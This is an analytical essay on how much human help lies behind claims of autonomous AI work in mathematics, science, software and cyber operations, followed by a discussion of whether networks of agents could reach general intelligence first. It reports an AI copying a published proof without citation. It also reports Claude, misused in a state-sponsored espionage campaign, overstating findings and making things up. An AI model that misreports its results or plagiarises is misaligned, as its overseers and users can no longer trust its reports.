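News reports gave slightly different results. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) placed UCLA second, ahead of ChatGPT, though the editors' decisions give them the same number of passes. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave ProofCouncil six or seven passes and ChatGPT four or five, because some solutions were close to the boundary for a pass. Howlett also notes that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "isn't really one model at all" but several combined in one framework. So the contest was between assembled systems, even where the name suggests a single model.

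ProofCouncil's six and Aletheia's six are scores on different problems, so they don't show which system is better. They are also scores for different kinds of unit. ProofCouncil submitted one answer per problem, and any choosing happened inside the system, where a council of models could advise on or improve an answer, so its score belongs to the system. The same $3,186 would have paid for about 27 complete runs of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but someone would then have needed a way to choose among the answers.

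People still did important work before the June test began. According to Castelvecchi, the ETH team asked mathematicians for practice problems, received 30 within days, and used them to fine-tune its system. An OpenAI researcher wrote the prompt for ChatGPT. The organisers had also tried the ten problems on other leading models, which solved none of them, so the set was probably harder than a random sample of research problems. None of this work gave a system an idea for a particular problem, but a description of the result should still mention it.

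### Ideas from earlier proofs

First Proof's rule covers human help during the work but doesn't stop a system from taking ideas from published papers. Richard Schwartz based Problem 2 on a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had recently proved. He wrote that a good graduate student who knew his proof might solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that it could take years for someone who didn't know the proof.

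Three systems passed Problem 2, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of his paper line by line, even using the same letters as labels, without citing it. The organisers say a person who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism. They still passed it because they gave most weight to correctness.

By contrast, ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, about randomly changing functions, used a new argument and proved a stronger intermediate result than the problem's contributors had. The contributors had needed four to five weeks and a mix of specialists. No person helped with either solution during the run, so both were equally autonomous in First Proof's sense, but much more of the mathematical thinking in the solution to Problem 5 was the system's own.

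A model can also copy existing work without searching for it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. They examined Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had copied existing solutions, but they acknowledge this check can't rule out indirect influence from training.

### Aletheia's levels and interaction cards

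Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose rating the AI's autonomy separately from the result's importance, because the two are easy to confuse in an announcement. Their autonomy scale has three levels. At Level H, people produce the core mathematics and the AI gives minor help. At Level C, both contribute something essential. At Level A, the AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

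The second scale rates the mathematical significance of a result, regardless of who or what produced it.

| Level | Significance |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, such as a student exercise |
| 1 | New, but below the standard of a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable in a good research journal |
| 3 | A major advance, of the kind found in the top five general journals |
| 4 | A landmark breakthrough |

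How much of a result is the AI's own therefore doesn't determine how important the result is. Feng, Trinh and colleagues rated none of their own results above Level 2. One of the results they rated A2 is a paper on eigenweights, constants that appear in formulas in arithmetic geometry. They rated another paper C2 because Aletheia supplied the overall strategy and key ideas and two mathematicians worked out the full proof, a reversal of the usual roles.

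They also publish a "human-AI interaction card" for some of their results, which lists the main exchanges in order. The card for the eigenweights paper looks like this in simplified form:

| Who | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Person | Asks for the eigenweights for groups of Type A |
| Aletheia | Gives a fully correct solution, using tools from algebraic combinatorics and elsewhere |
| Person | Asks for Type C |
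| Aletheia | Gives a fully correct solution by adapting the same tools |
| Person | Asks for Type D |
| Aletheia | Gives a fully correct solution by adapting the same tools again |

The card supports the A rating. The person asked three related questions but suggested no method. The method came from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the problem. People wrote the final paper because they believed only people can take responsibility for its contents.

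Because the card covers only a successful conversation, it shows who contributed to this result but not how unusual the result was. The paper grew out of a wider effort to test AI on research problems, and the AI made no progress by itself on most of them.

A card can also leave out a choice that affects the score. Aletheia's card for First Proof lists the pasted problems, Aletheia's response, the checking prompt and Gemini's response to it. It has no row for the choice of a preferred solution, although that choice raised the total from five to six.

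### The Erdős problems

A survey of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how many failures can lie behind a few successes. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an earlier version of Aletheia on all 700 problems that an online database then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues summarise what happened:

- Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct.
- Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.
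- Only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had intended.
- In nine of those 13 cases, a solution already existed in the literature. Aletheia had identified five of these solutions and rediscovered the other four.

That left four results, about 0.6% of the problems, that Google credits to Aletheia as autonomous. Two of them answered only one part of a multi-part problem. Google's experts didn't think any of the four was enough for a research paper by itself.

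Feng, Trinh and colleagues rate these results at Level A because people only corrected minor inaccuracies in the proofs. That rating fairly describes who did the mathematics in each proof, but people also had to find the good answers. Of the 200 answers with clear verdicts, only about one in 15 was correct and addressed the intended question. Without the mathematicians, Google would have had a large set of mostly wrong proofs and no reliable way to tell which to announce.

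*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a similar search by a different agent, which resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. The rates aren't directly comparable, since the agents and the sets of problems differed. People had already written the 353 problems in a formal language, so software could check the proofs.

The number of attempts matters just as much for larger collections. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. To judge how far they are its model's own work, a reader would need to know how many problems the model attempted and who decided which results to release.

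### Who decides what the question means?

The other 50 technically correct answers in the Erdős survey were valid proofs of something Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Feng, Trinh and colleagues observe that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to answer whichever interpretation is easiest. A person who clarifies the question beforehand can therefore help substantially without suggesting how to prove anything.

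Before AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, attempted problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated them into a formal language, in which each statement has one exact meaning and software can check each step of a proof. The translators didn't have to know how to solve the problems, and the proofs were AlphaProof's own. But human contestants have to interpret the problems themselves, so AlphaProof and its translators share the credit for solving the problems as contestants saw them. Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical language, so it needs no translators, but it can misread the question, and software can't check its proofs.

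Formal proofs greatly reduce the need for an expert to choose among attempts, because software can reject the invalid ones. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a proof that an AI system called Aristotle wrote in the formal language Lean as the first autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem with no known earlier solution. The format made people more confident that the proof was correct but also made it hard to read, so a mathematician wrote an ordinary version with substantial help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand. That work came after the proof was complete, so it doesn't make the proof any less Aristotle's own. A mistake in the formal statement of the problem would be more serious, because Lean could then accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

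## What human work lies behind claims in science, software and cyber operations?

In the best-known claims from these fields, AI did most of the steps, while people chose the task, supplied what the AI worked with and decided what to do with the results. Human help is harder to trace here than in a proof, because the work passes through laboratories, existing software and other people's data. Sorting the help by the stage at which it entered the work makes it easier to judge.

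### Before, during and after

| Stage | Human contribution | Would a person in the same job get it from colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Choosing the problem | Often, from a supervisor or client |
| Before | Preparing data | Often |
| Before | Building the setup | Usually a general one, rarely one designed around a single task |
| During | Hints | Yes, though whoever supplies the main idea would expect credit |
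| During | Approvals | Yes |
| During | Repairs | Yes for broken equipment, much less for repeated errors of reasoning |
| During | Physical labour | Often, from technicians |
| After | Selecting among finished attempts | Rarely |
| After | Checking | Yes, from reviewers |
| After | Writing up | Sometimes, from co-authors |
| After | Publicising | Yes |

The last column matters when someone claims that an AI has matched a person at a job. A doctoral student may get a topic from a supervisor, measurements from a technician and comments from a friend, and the thesis is still the student's. An AI that needs the same help can still be the student's equal. But an AI that needs a person to pick the best of, say, thirty theses has had an advantage the student didn't have. A claim that the AI worked alone is stricter, because even the help that colleagues normally give counts against it.

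People can affect a result by choosing the problem, even if they do no further work on it. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with what Anthropic calls minimal human involvement beyond the first prompt. Over 20% of the designs worked, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. People had chosen the targets, and a different choice could have given a very different average. Anthropic published the prompt, so readers can see what else people contributed at the start.

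### The removal test

To find out how much a human input mattered, one can ask what would have happened without it. There might have been no result, a later one, a worse one, or the same one.

Replacing a human input with the simplest substitute is more informative than deleting it. Deletion makes even trivial help look essential, since nothing happens if nobody starts the program. With substitution, an approval becomes an automatic yes, and an expert's choice among ten answers becomes a random draw or a fixed rule. If the result still holds, the person contributed little to it. By this test, the experts' choices in Google's First Proof entry added one solved problem compared with always using the better agent.

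Some inputs also duplicate each other. If two reviewers would each have caught the same error, removing one of them would not let it through, but removing both would. Measuring what such inputs contribute therefore requires removing them together.

### The AI Scientist's accepted paper

Sakana AI announced in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that a fully AI-generated paper had passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The system, AI Scientist-v2, is a harness that takes existing language models through the stages of a research project. It proposed the hypothesis, wrote and ran the code, analysed the data and wrote the whole paper. In *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that people give the system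 only a general direction, such as finding something interesting to study about how AI learns.

People built the harness, picked a workshop and set a broad topic to suit it before the system started work. Afterwards, they looked through the papers it had generated and submitted the three they thought best for quality and variety. Sakana AI's announcement doesn't give the number of papers they chose from.

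Sakana AI's researchers may also have helped during the work. The company says they encouraged the system to repeat the papers' experiments several times to make the results more reliable. An experienced colleague might well give a student the same advice, but it is more help than choosing a topic and three papers. Sakana AI doesn't make clear whether this happened before the papers went to the reviewers.

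The workshop's reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists their scores:

| Subject of the paper | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A method for improving how neural networks generalise | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Detecting pests with deep learning | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| The effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

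Only the first paper scored above the average threshold for acceptance. Sakana AI withdrew it before publication, as agreed beforehand, so the word "Publication" in the announcement's title is misleading. Because of the withdrawal, the organisers never carried out their own final review. Sakana AI acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper, while the technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2*, states that it would have been accepted if a person had written it. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that the organisers confirmed the paper would likely have been accepted.

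How much the selection mattered depends on how many papers the system generated, and that number is missing. Suppose one in ten of its papers is good enough for the workshop. Three papers drawn at random would include at least one good one 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). If people can pick the best three of thirty, the chance rises to 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the system generated only three papers, the selection contributed nothing. Reviewers would see three submissions in each case and could not tell the difference.

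The choice of workshop passes the parity comparison more easily, because human researchers also send their papers where they have the best chance. It probably still mattered a great deal, because the workshop welcomed negative results, which the successful paper reported, and Sakana AI puts acceptance rates at such workshops at 60% to 70%, compared with 20% to 30% at the main conferences. Sakana AI's researchers judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

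Sakana AI contrasts its papers with those another group submitted to a different ICLR track. People wrote the related work sections of those papers, polished the language and corrected the citations. The AI Scientist had no such help, and its papers were worse for it. For example, it credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author, and shelvia-w, in *Sakana's AI Scientist-Generated Research Papers Reviewed at ICLR 2025 Workshop!*, lists incorrect experimental details and a tendency to overclaim among its weaknesses. Sakana AI is right that its system did more of the writing, but polishing a paper may well affect its chances of acceptance less than choosing it from many candidates.

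The evidence supports the claim that AI Scientist-v2 wrote a paper, with no human edits, that scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold, and that this paper was one of three that researchers had selected from an unreported number of papers.

### The enzyme system

A year and a half later, Anthropic made a larger claim about a laboratory science. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system's repeated stretches of DNA resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding a "Claude-led discovery". The Indian Express gave its report a milder title, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

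About 950 agents running Claude Mythos 5 spent 21 hours searching a database of 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, then narrowed the list to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20.

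SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes how AI agents discovered a pattern of repeats in DNA. The researchers had prompted the agents to look for unknown partner genes next to the enzyme, but hadn't mentioned repeats. One agent sent another to examine the DNA just before an unusual group of these genes. The second agent read the sequence as plain text, noticed a short pattern repeating at regular intervals, and called the region "spectacular". It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for people to review.

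In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues base their claim of autonomy on this step. They explain that ordinary genome-search software sorts sequences by features people specified in advance, so it misses other anomalies. An agent that notices something nobody told it to look for has done part of the work that used to need an expert.

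Anthropic says its researchers contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory experiments, but Centrum.cz's *Co v éře AI vlastně znamená „objev“?* points out that people also decided this candidate was worth testing. They then produced the relevant DNA regions in the laboratory and found that some of the repeated regions give rise to short RNA molecules. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* adds that people were responsible for the final interpretation.

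Under the removal test, these inputs differ in how much they mattered. Without the experiments, the result would have been an interesting pattern in a database, with no evidence that cells do anything with it. A biologist who works at a computer would normally rely on colleagues for such experiments too, so this help doesn't count against a claim that Claude matched that biologist. The researchers also chose which of the 20 candidates to test. A random pick would probably have been a different candidate, although the agent's enthusiastic report may have made their choice easy.

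The prompt is harder to assess. It named a family of enzymes that had already given biotechnology useful tools, and it told the agents to look beside the enzyme, where the repeats were. A prompt to find anything interesting in the whole database might have produced nothing. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, stresses this kind of expertise in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He notes that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that its lead author used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

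### The Copenhagen group's earlier work

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reported that his team had identified and characterised the sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons". He had used Claude extensively, and says it had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his correspondence with collaborators. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reported him saying that the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

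Mestre suggests two explanations. The model could have picked up information about his work in training, or Anthropic's scientists could have known more beforehand and directed the search more closely than the announcement suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible, but acknowledges that he can't prove Anthropic took his team's work. It could also be a coincidence, since research groups often reach the same result independently.

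Published research could also have helped. Diario TI notes that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described a related enzyme in a giant virus and a non-coding region beside it. Anthropic cites the earlier work on the enzyme and claims only that the combination of enzyme, repeats and partner gene is new.

If Mestre's team found the system in 2022, as he says, Claude wasn't the first to find it, but it could still have found it without help. If Claude had learned the finding from his files, the most important human contribution would have come before the search, from people Anthropic didn't name. The agents' session records can show what Claude examined and what the researchers told it during the search, but not where its sense of what was interesting came from.

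Outside researchers could give the same prompt and database to Claude several times and count how often it reports the repeats, to see whether the discovery was luck. They could also try an older model whose training ended before Mestre shared his work. If that model found the pattern, Mestre's first explanation would become much less likely. They would learn less from a failure, because the older model might simply be less capable.

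On present evidence, Claude agents searched where Anthropic's scientists had directed them and noticed a repeated DNA pattern beside a known type of enzyme, and the scientists then showed that some of these repeats produce short RNAs. The function of this genetic system is unknown, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes. It is premature to call it "previously unknown" while the Copenhagen group's claim remains unresolved.

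### Porting Bun to Rust

Software claims often depend on human work finished long before the agents started. In July 2026, about 50 agent workflows, supervised by one engineer, ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language so that it behaves the same way. Bun's developers had originally written it mainly in a language called Zig.

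The agents didn't have to decide what Bun should do, because its developers had settled that over several years and the old code recorded their decisions in detail. Existing tests could also show where the new version behaved differently, so software could reject many bad attempts without the engineer reading them. Readers who see the headline and compare one engineer with the team such a project would normally need may overlook this earlier work.

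Without the original program to port, the agents would have had to design a program for running JavaScript, which is a different and probably much harder task. Removing only the tests would have left the task the same but made errors harder to find, so the engineer would have had to do much more checking.

Human programmers doing the port would receive the same code and tests, so the port is good evidence of how few people such a project now needs, but only weak evidence that agents could have created Bun.

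The ratio of 50 workflows to one engineer doesn't measure the engineer's contribution. If the engineer only started the workflows and accepted whatever passed the tests, a simple program could have done the same, and the port would be almost entirely the agents' work. If the engineer instead decided how to divide the code and noticed that several workflows were repeating the same mistake, the project might have failed without that work. A safe description is that about 50 agent workflows rewrote an existing program in another language under one engineer's supervision.

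### What a percentage leaves out

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in a spying operation against about 30 organisations. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, and that people had needed to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign.

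A share like this depends on what counts as a step. If a project has 45 steps by AI and five decisions by people, the AI's share is 90%. Counting each AI step as ten smaller actions raises the share to 450 out of 455, or about 99%, although the project hasn't changed. If the share is measured in hours instead, and the AI finishes its steps in one hour while the people spend four hours on their decisions, the AI's share is 20%.

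Even if people agree on how to count steps, the AI's share of them doesn't show how much the human decisions mattered. Suppose an AI does 90% of a project's steps without error, and people make five decisions that must all be right for the project to succeed. If the AI would have made each decision correctly 99% of the time, it would have succeeded without people about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). If it would have been right only half the time, it would have succeeded about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

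In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and built the harness before the work began. As the work proceeded, they approved the move from one stage to the next and decided which stolen data to keep. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up.

This campaign wouldn't have happened if people hadn't chosen the targets and built the harness. Their approvals may have mattered much less. If the attackers nearly always approved what Claude proposed, automatic approval would have produced almost the same campaign, but if they often stopped Claude from pursuing false leads, the approvals helped it succeed. A count of four to six decisions doesn't show which happened, so it would help to know how often people refused or changed Claude's proposals.

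A human hacker in a state-sponsored group would also receive targets from superiors and need permission for important steps, so Claude's reliance on people for these is compatible with the claim that it did much of a hacker's job. The need to check Claude's work is a better reason to doubt the claim, because a hacker who regularly reported successes that hadn't happened would be of limited use without close supervision.

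The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for others to confirm its account. The report supports the claim that Claude did most of the operational work, by Anthropic's count, in a campaign that people planned, equipped and steered at its most important points.

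## Can an ecosystem reach general intelligence before any one system does?

An ecosystem of separately built AI systems could meet a definition of general intelligence even if no system in it does, because agents that exchange work can finish tasks that none of them could finish alone. If the definition allows networks, a network will meet it no later than the first single system does, for the same reason that specialists could never complete the Metaculus tests later than one system. But if the model that adds the network's last missing ability can also do everything else, both will meet the definition at the same time.

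### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent with its own long-term goals. Companies already supplied AI mostly as services, such as translation, image recognition and web search. Each service does a limited job with limited resources and then stops. Drexler expected services to spread until together they could do nearly anything people wanted, and he called the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

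A bounded service can still be very capable. A translation system might improve by learning history, chemistry and psychology, and could eventually translate better than any person, but it would still only turn one text into another.

New tasks wouldn't require a general agent, because some services would build other services. Drexler reasoned that AI will gradually automate human tasks, and that this includes AI research because it consists of human tasks. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a talk, Drexler (2019) concludes that "Automated service development is general intelligence." Suppose an archive wants a system that reads old land registers. One service interprets the request, another suggests a design, others train and test the system, and another monitors it after release. None of these services needs to be able to read a land register, and the finished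 system doesn't need to know how to build AI.

Drexler also expected high-level services to come before general agents, because an agent that keeps redesigning itself would be harder to build than services that develop other services. That may be true, but a general system doesn't have to redesign itself. Today's large language models do many kinds of work with weights that stay fixed until their developers release new ones. Drexler's argument shows that general ability doesn't require a general agent, but it gives less reason to think the services will come first.

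### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply a similar idea to the arrival of AGI, which they define as a general-purpose system that can do any task people can routinely do. They propose that AGI may first arrive as patchwork AGI, in a network of agents that each fall short of this level.

Their argument begins with the uneven skills of current models, which can solve a PhD-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. They also point out that most models had time horizons under three hours on software tasks. That evidence is already dated, since METR has measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

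Cost and harness design push agents to specialise. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, and other companies have a reason to supply cheap agents for particular needs. A harness built for one field contains knowledge of that field and makes the model follow the field's usual steps. This can improve the agent's work in that field and make it worse elsewhere, so two agents with the same model can have different skills.

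Specialist agents can combine their skills only if they can find each other and exchange work. Common protocols make this easier. The Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different builders communicate. In Tomašev and colleagues' example, a coordinating agent has specialists find documents, extract figures and analyse trends. It then writes a financial report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

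How quickly this happens depends on the cost of connecting agents. If it stays high, the network stays sparse and general ability comes later, if at all. Standards that bring the cost close to zero could make the network grow very quickly. A coordinating agent that assigns tasks more sensibly could also cause a sudden improvement. Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI could emerge without a central coordinator, if agents borrow or buy skills directly from one another.

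### A network that passes while its members fail

Suppose a definition of AGI requires an AI to complete 90 of 100 professional tasks. Each task needs one or more of three skills: writing, calculating and interpreting images. Three companies each sell an agent that has only one of the skills. An agent that needs help finds another in a public directory and hands over part of the work. Let h be the probability that a handoff succeeds.

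| Skills needed | Tasks | Completed by each agent alone | Completed by the network, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Two | 30 | 0 | 30h |
| Three | 10 | 0 | 10h² |

The network's average score is therefore

60 + 30h + 10h².

If 70% of handoffs succeed, the network completes about 86 tasks and does not meet the definition. If 80% succeed, it completes slightly more than 90 and meets it. Each agent still completes only 20 tasks alone, so the improvement comes entirely from better handoffs. Sending each task to the best agent without handoffs would complete only 60 tasks, because the other 40 need at least two agents.

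Tomašev and colleagues propose a test based on tasks like those 40. An observer should look for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of cognitive work to meet a threshold for general intelligence. The range of tasks is essential because a group that can only write financial reports is not generally intelligent, even if none of its members could write them alone.

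Tomašev and colleagues don't give numbers for "routinely" or for a sufficient range, and they concede that patchwork AGI may lack a clear moment of arrival. In the example, the network passes when h reaches about 79%, but its score rises only a little at that point, and a threshold of 85 would have given an earlier date. They therefore suggest also tracking trends, such as the difficulty of the tasks that the best groups can complete and the formation of stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A forecasting question could still resolve on a particular day, but the date would depend on the chosen threshold and on when someone ran the test.

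### Would an integrated agent do better?

An integrated agent has an advantage in training. If a developer trains one system on a whole job, the outcome can change every part of the system. Separately owned services each improve for their own customers, so a translation company may have no reason to fix a subtle ambiguity that causes trouble only for another company's legal agent. Like other groups of agents, services can also lose information in the messages they exchange. If these losses are large, customers will prefer the integrated agent, and developers will build it.

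In 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that choose their own actions would outperform tools that only advise people, partly because acting lets a system decide what information to gather and learn from the results. This is a strong argument against relying on passive tools, but a weaker one against a network of agents, since its members can also act and learn.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) broadly agreed with Drexler that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single AI did. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge into something like a single goal-directed agent. He also suggested that CAIS might describe only an early stage of AI development and become less accurate once AI became truly dangerous.

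Drexler replied that the services model can use integrated training too. A developer can train a service from start to finish on a bounded job, then combine it with others to cover a broader range of jobs. Any technique that could produce a powerful general agent could also produce better services. He saw little extra value in the general agent, because services that build new services would already provide the flexibility people wanted from it.

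This answers the claim that services can't use the best training methods, but not the claim that they lose something when work passes between them. That loss probably varies by job. A request to translate a contract and then check one tax clause loses little when it moves between agents, while a research project in which every result changes the plan could lose a lot. Even if Ngo is right, an ecosystem could still reach general intelligence first if it does so before the services merge.

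### The rise of general models

Developments since 2019 have weakened the case that an ecosystem will reach general intelligence first. Drexler had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but he later acknowledged that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many of them. The same model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. People still turn general models into focused services with prompts and extra training, which fits his picture. But if each member of the network is a general model with a different prompt, the others may be able to do little that it can't.

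Genewein and colleagues likewise observe that specialisation in current groups of agents is often superficial, and that their efficiency gains often come from working in parallel. They leave open how much a group of similar models can gain beyond this. Their route to superintelligence through large collectives, such as automated companies or markets of agents, starts with agents that already have human-level general intelligence. The paper therefore supports the claim that a network can surpass its members, but not the claim that a network will be the first AGI.

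The cost argument in *Distributional AGI Safety* has the same limitation. A cheap specialist can attract customers even if an expensive general model could do the same job, just as companies buy calculators although their accountants can do arithmetic. An economy full of specialists might therefore develop after the first AGI. The network reaches general intelligence first only if every single system, whatever its price, lacks some of the necessary skills.

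Liao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why such gaps might persist, which they call the "Average Trap". Suppose a model must do several tasks, task k makes up a share αₖ of the work, and θₖ is the setting of the model's weights that is best for task k. A single model has to use one setting, θ, for all of them. Compared with a set of specialists, its extra error is approximately

Σ (αₖ/2) ‖θ − θₖ‖²,

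where the distance counts for more on tasks that are more sensitive to changes in the weights. With two equally common and equally sensitive tasks whose best settings are 0 and 2, the best compromise is 1. The single model then has an extra error of 0.5 in these units, while two specialists have none.

The penalty disappears if one setting is best for both tasks. Large networks often have many settings that do a task equally well, and the wording of a request can determine which task they perform. One set of weights could then do legal work when given a contract and programming when given a bug. Liao and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming in their proof that different tasks have different best settings.

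They also calculate that a single learner needs far more data than a group of specialists. If the full problem takes 10 numbers to describe but each of ten separate tasks takes only 2, reducing the error to 0.1 requires on the order of 10¹⁰ examples for the single learner and 10⁴ for the specialists, ignoring constants. But the calculation assumes that the specialists start with the correct division into tasks and that the single learner never discovers it, so the real advantage could be much smaller. Gaps could persist for the reason this argument gives, but the success of general models is evidence that developers can close many of them without a network.

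### Coordination costs

Coordination problems can cancel the benefit of agents' complementary skills. If a project passes through ten agents and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, the project succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A network of agents can also have too many specialists as well as too few, because finding the right agent becomes harder as the number of agents grows. In Liao and colleagues' analysis, a neural network that chooses among K agents has an error rate proportional to √K for a fixed amount of training data, so four times as many agents means about twice the error rate.

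Liao and colleagues acknowledge that systems of several agents often fail because of poor design, misunderstandings between agents and difficulty in checking results. They reply that better arrangements can prevent errors from spreading, such as having a critic check the work after a long chain of steps or having several agents vote before an important decision. This is a good reply for a designed system, but an ecosystem has no designer to decide where to put these checks.

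A market might supply some of this organisation. Customers could avoid agents with bad records and pay some agents to check others' work. Tomašev and colleagues propose reputation systems and deposits that an agent would lose if it acted negligently. These are safety measures, but they could also make handoffs more reliable. They add that digital agents can communicate faster than people, and that one coordinator could deal with every agent directly instead of going through layers of management.

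Fast communication doesn't make step-by-step work easier to divide, and groups did worse than single agents on such work in the Minecraft experiments. If general intelligence is defined to include step-by-step work, the network may need the same improvements as a single agent to reach it.

### Plural intelligence

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of a single dominant AI mind is almost certainly wrong. They describe earlier leaps in intelligence as the formation of new social units through language, writing and institutions. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain didn't need to understand the economy for the accounting system to help manage it. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents or more.

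Part of their evidence comes from individual models. They report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason step by step, produce something like a debate between different points of view, and that this helps explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. This supports the value of debate, but it also suggests that one model can provide several points of view by itself, so it is poor evidence that the first general intelligence will be a network of separate systems.

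Evans and colleagues also consider a different unit, one that includes people. They expect people and AI to form "centaurs", groups in which one person may direct many agents or one AI may serve many people, and they state that humans remain in the loop. Their prediction could come true even if no collection of AI systems is generally intelligent without people.

### The triviality objection

Counting people as part of the system risks making the milestone trivial, because the world economy includes people and so can already do everything they can. Adding a chatbot to the economy doesn't create AGI, and neither does adding a million agents if they pass every difficult question to a person.

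Tomašev and colleagues accept that human participation arguably trivialises patchwork AGI, but they argue that this depends on what the people do. A network would still count as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if its agents gave people only narrow, highly specialised or physical tasks, and the agents alone set the objectives and coordinated the work. By this rule, the network could hire a technician to pour a chemical but couldn't ask a scientist what to investigate.

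The paper's description of a mature agent economy seems to fail this condition, because people's main role in it would be "orchestration and verification". Orchestration means coordinating the work, which the weaker definition reserves for the agents. The paper therefore describes two different units, an economy that people coordinate and a collective that hires people.

The removal test can show how much a network depends on people. Genewein and colleagues consider, but don't adopt, a definition of superintelligence under which a system performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. The same comparison works for weaker systems. In the three-agent example, suppose the image agent is a group of people who label pictures, and 95% of handoffs succeed. The network completes about 98 tasks with them and about 50 without. Because the labelling is narrow, the network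 still meets the weaker definition, even though it can't do about half of its work without people.

The size of that loss doesn't show who sets the objectives, and neither does a list of 100 tasks, because the list itself supplies them. To find out, an observer would have to give the network a broad aim and a budget, then record who proposed and approved each smaller goal. But a customer or owner has usually chosen the broad aim. If that counts as setting the objectives, almost no commercial network qualifies. Otherwise, someone has to decide how detailed a person's instructions can be before they count.

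Narrowness is also hard to measure. A person can answer "Is this plan sensible?" in one word, but may need years of experience and good general judgement to do so. Ten thousand narrow questions to ten thousand experts could together supply everything the agents lack. A limit on the size of each human task would not prevent this, so the rule also needs a limit on the total range of human help.

The proposed line is therefore partly measurable. With complete records, an observer could report what people did and how much performance falls without them. But whether the agents are "solely responsible" for the objectives depends on a convention that Tomašev and colleagues don't provide. Their answer keeps the idea from being trivial in principle, but doesn't yet give a test two observers would apply the same way.

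### What an observer could verify

In the example with three agents, an observer could give all 100 tasks to the network, grade the results and record the total cost. The observer could also test each agent separately and find that it completes only 20. Repeating the network test would show whether the network's success was routine.

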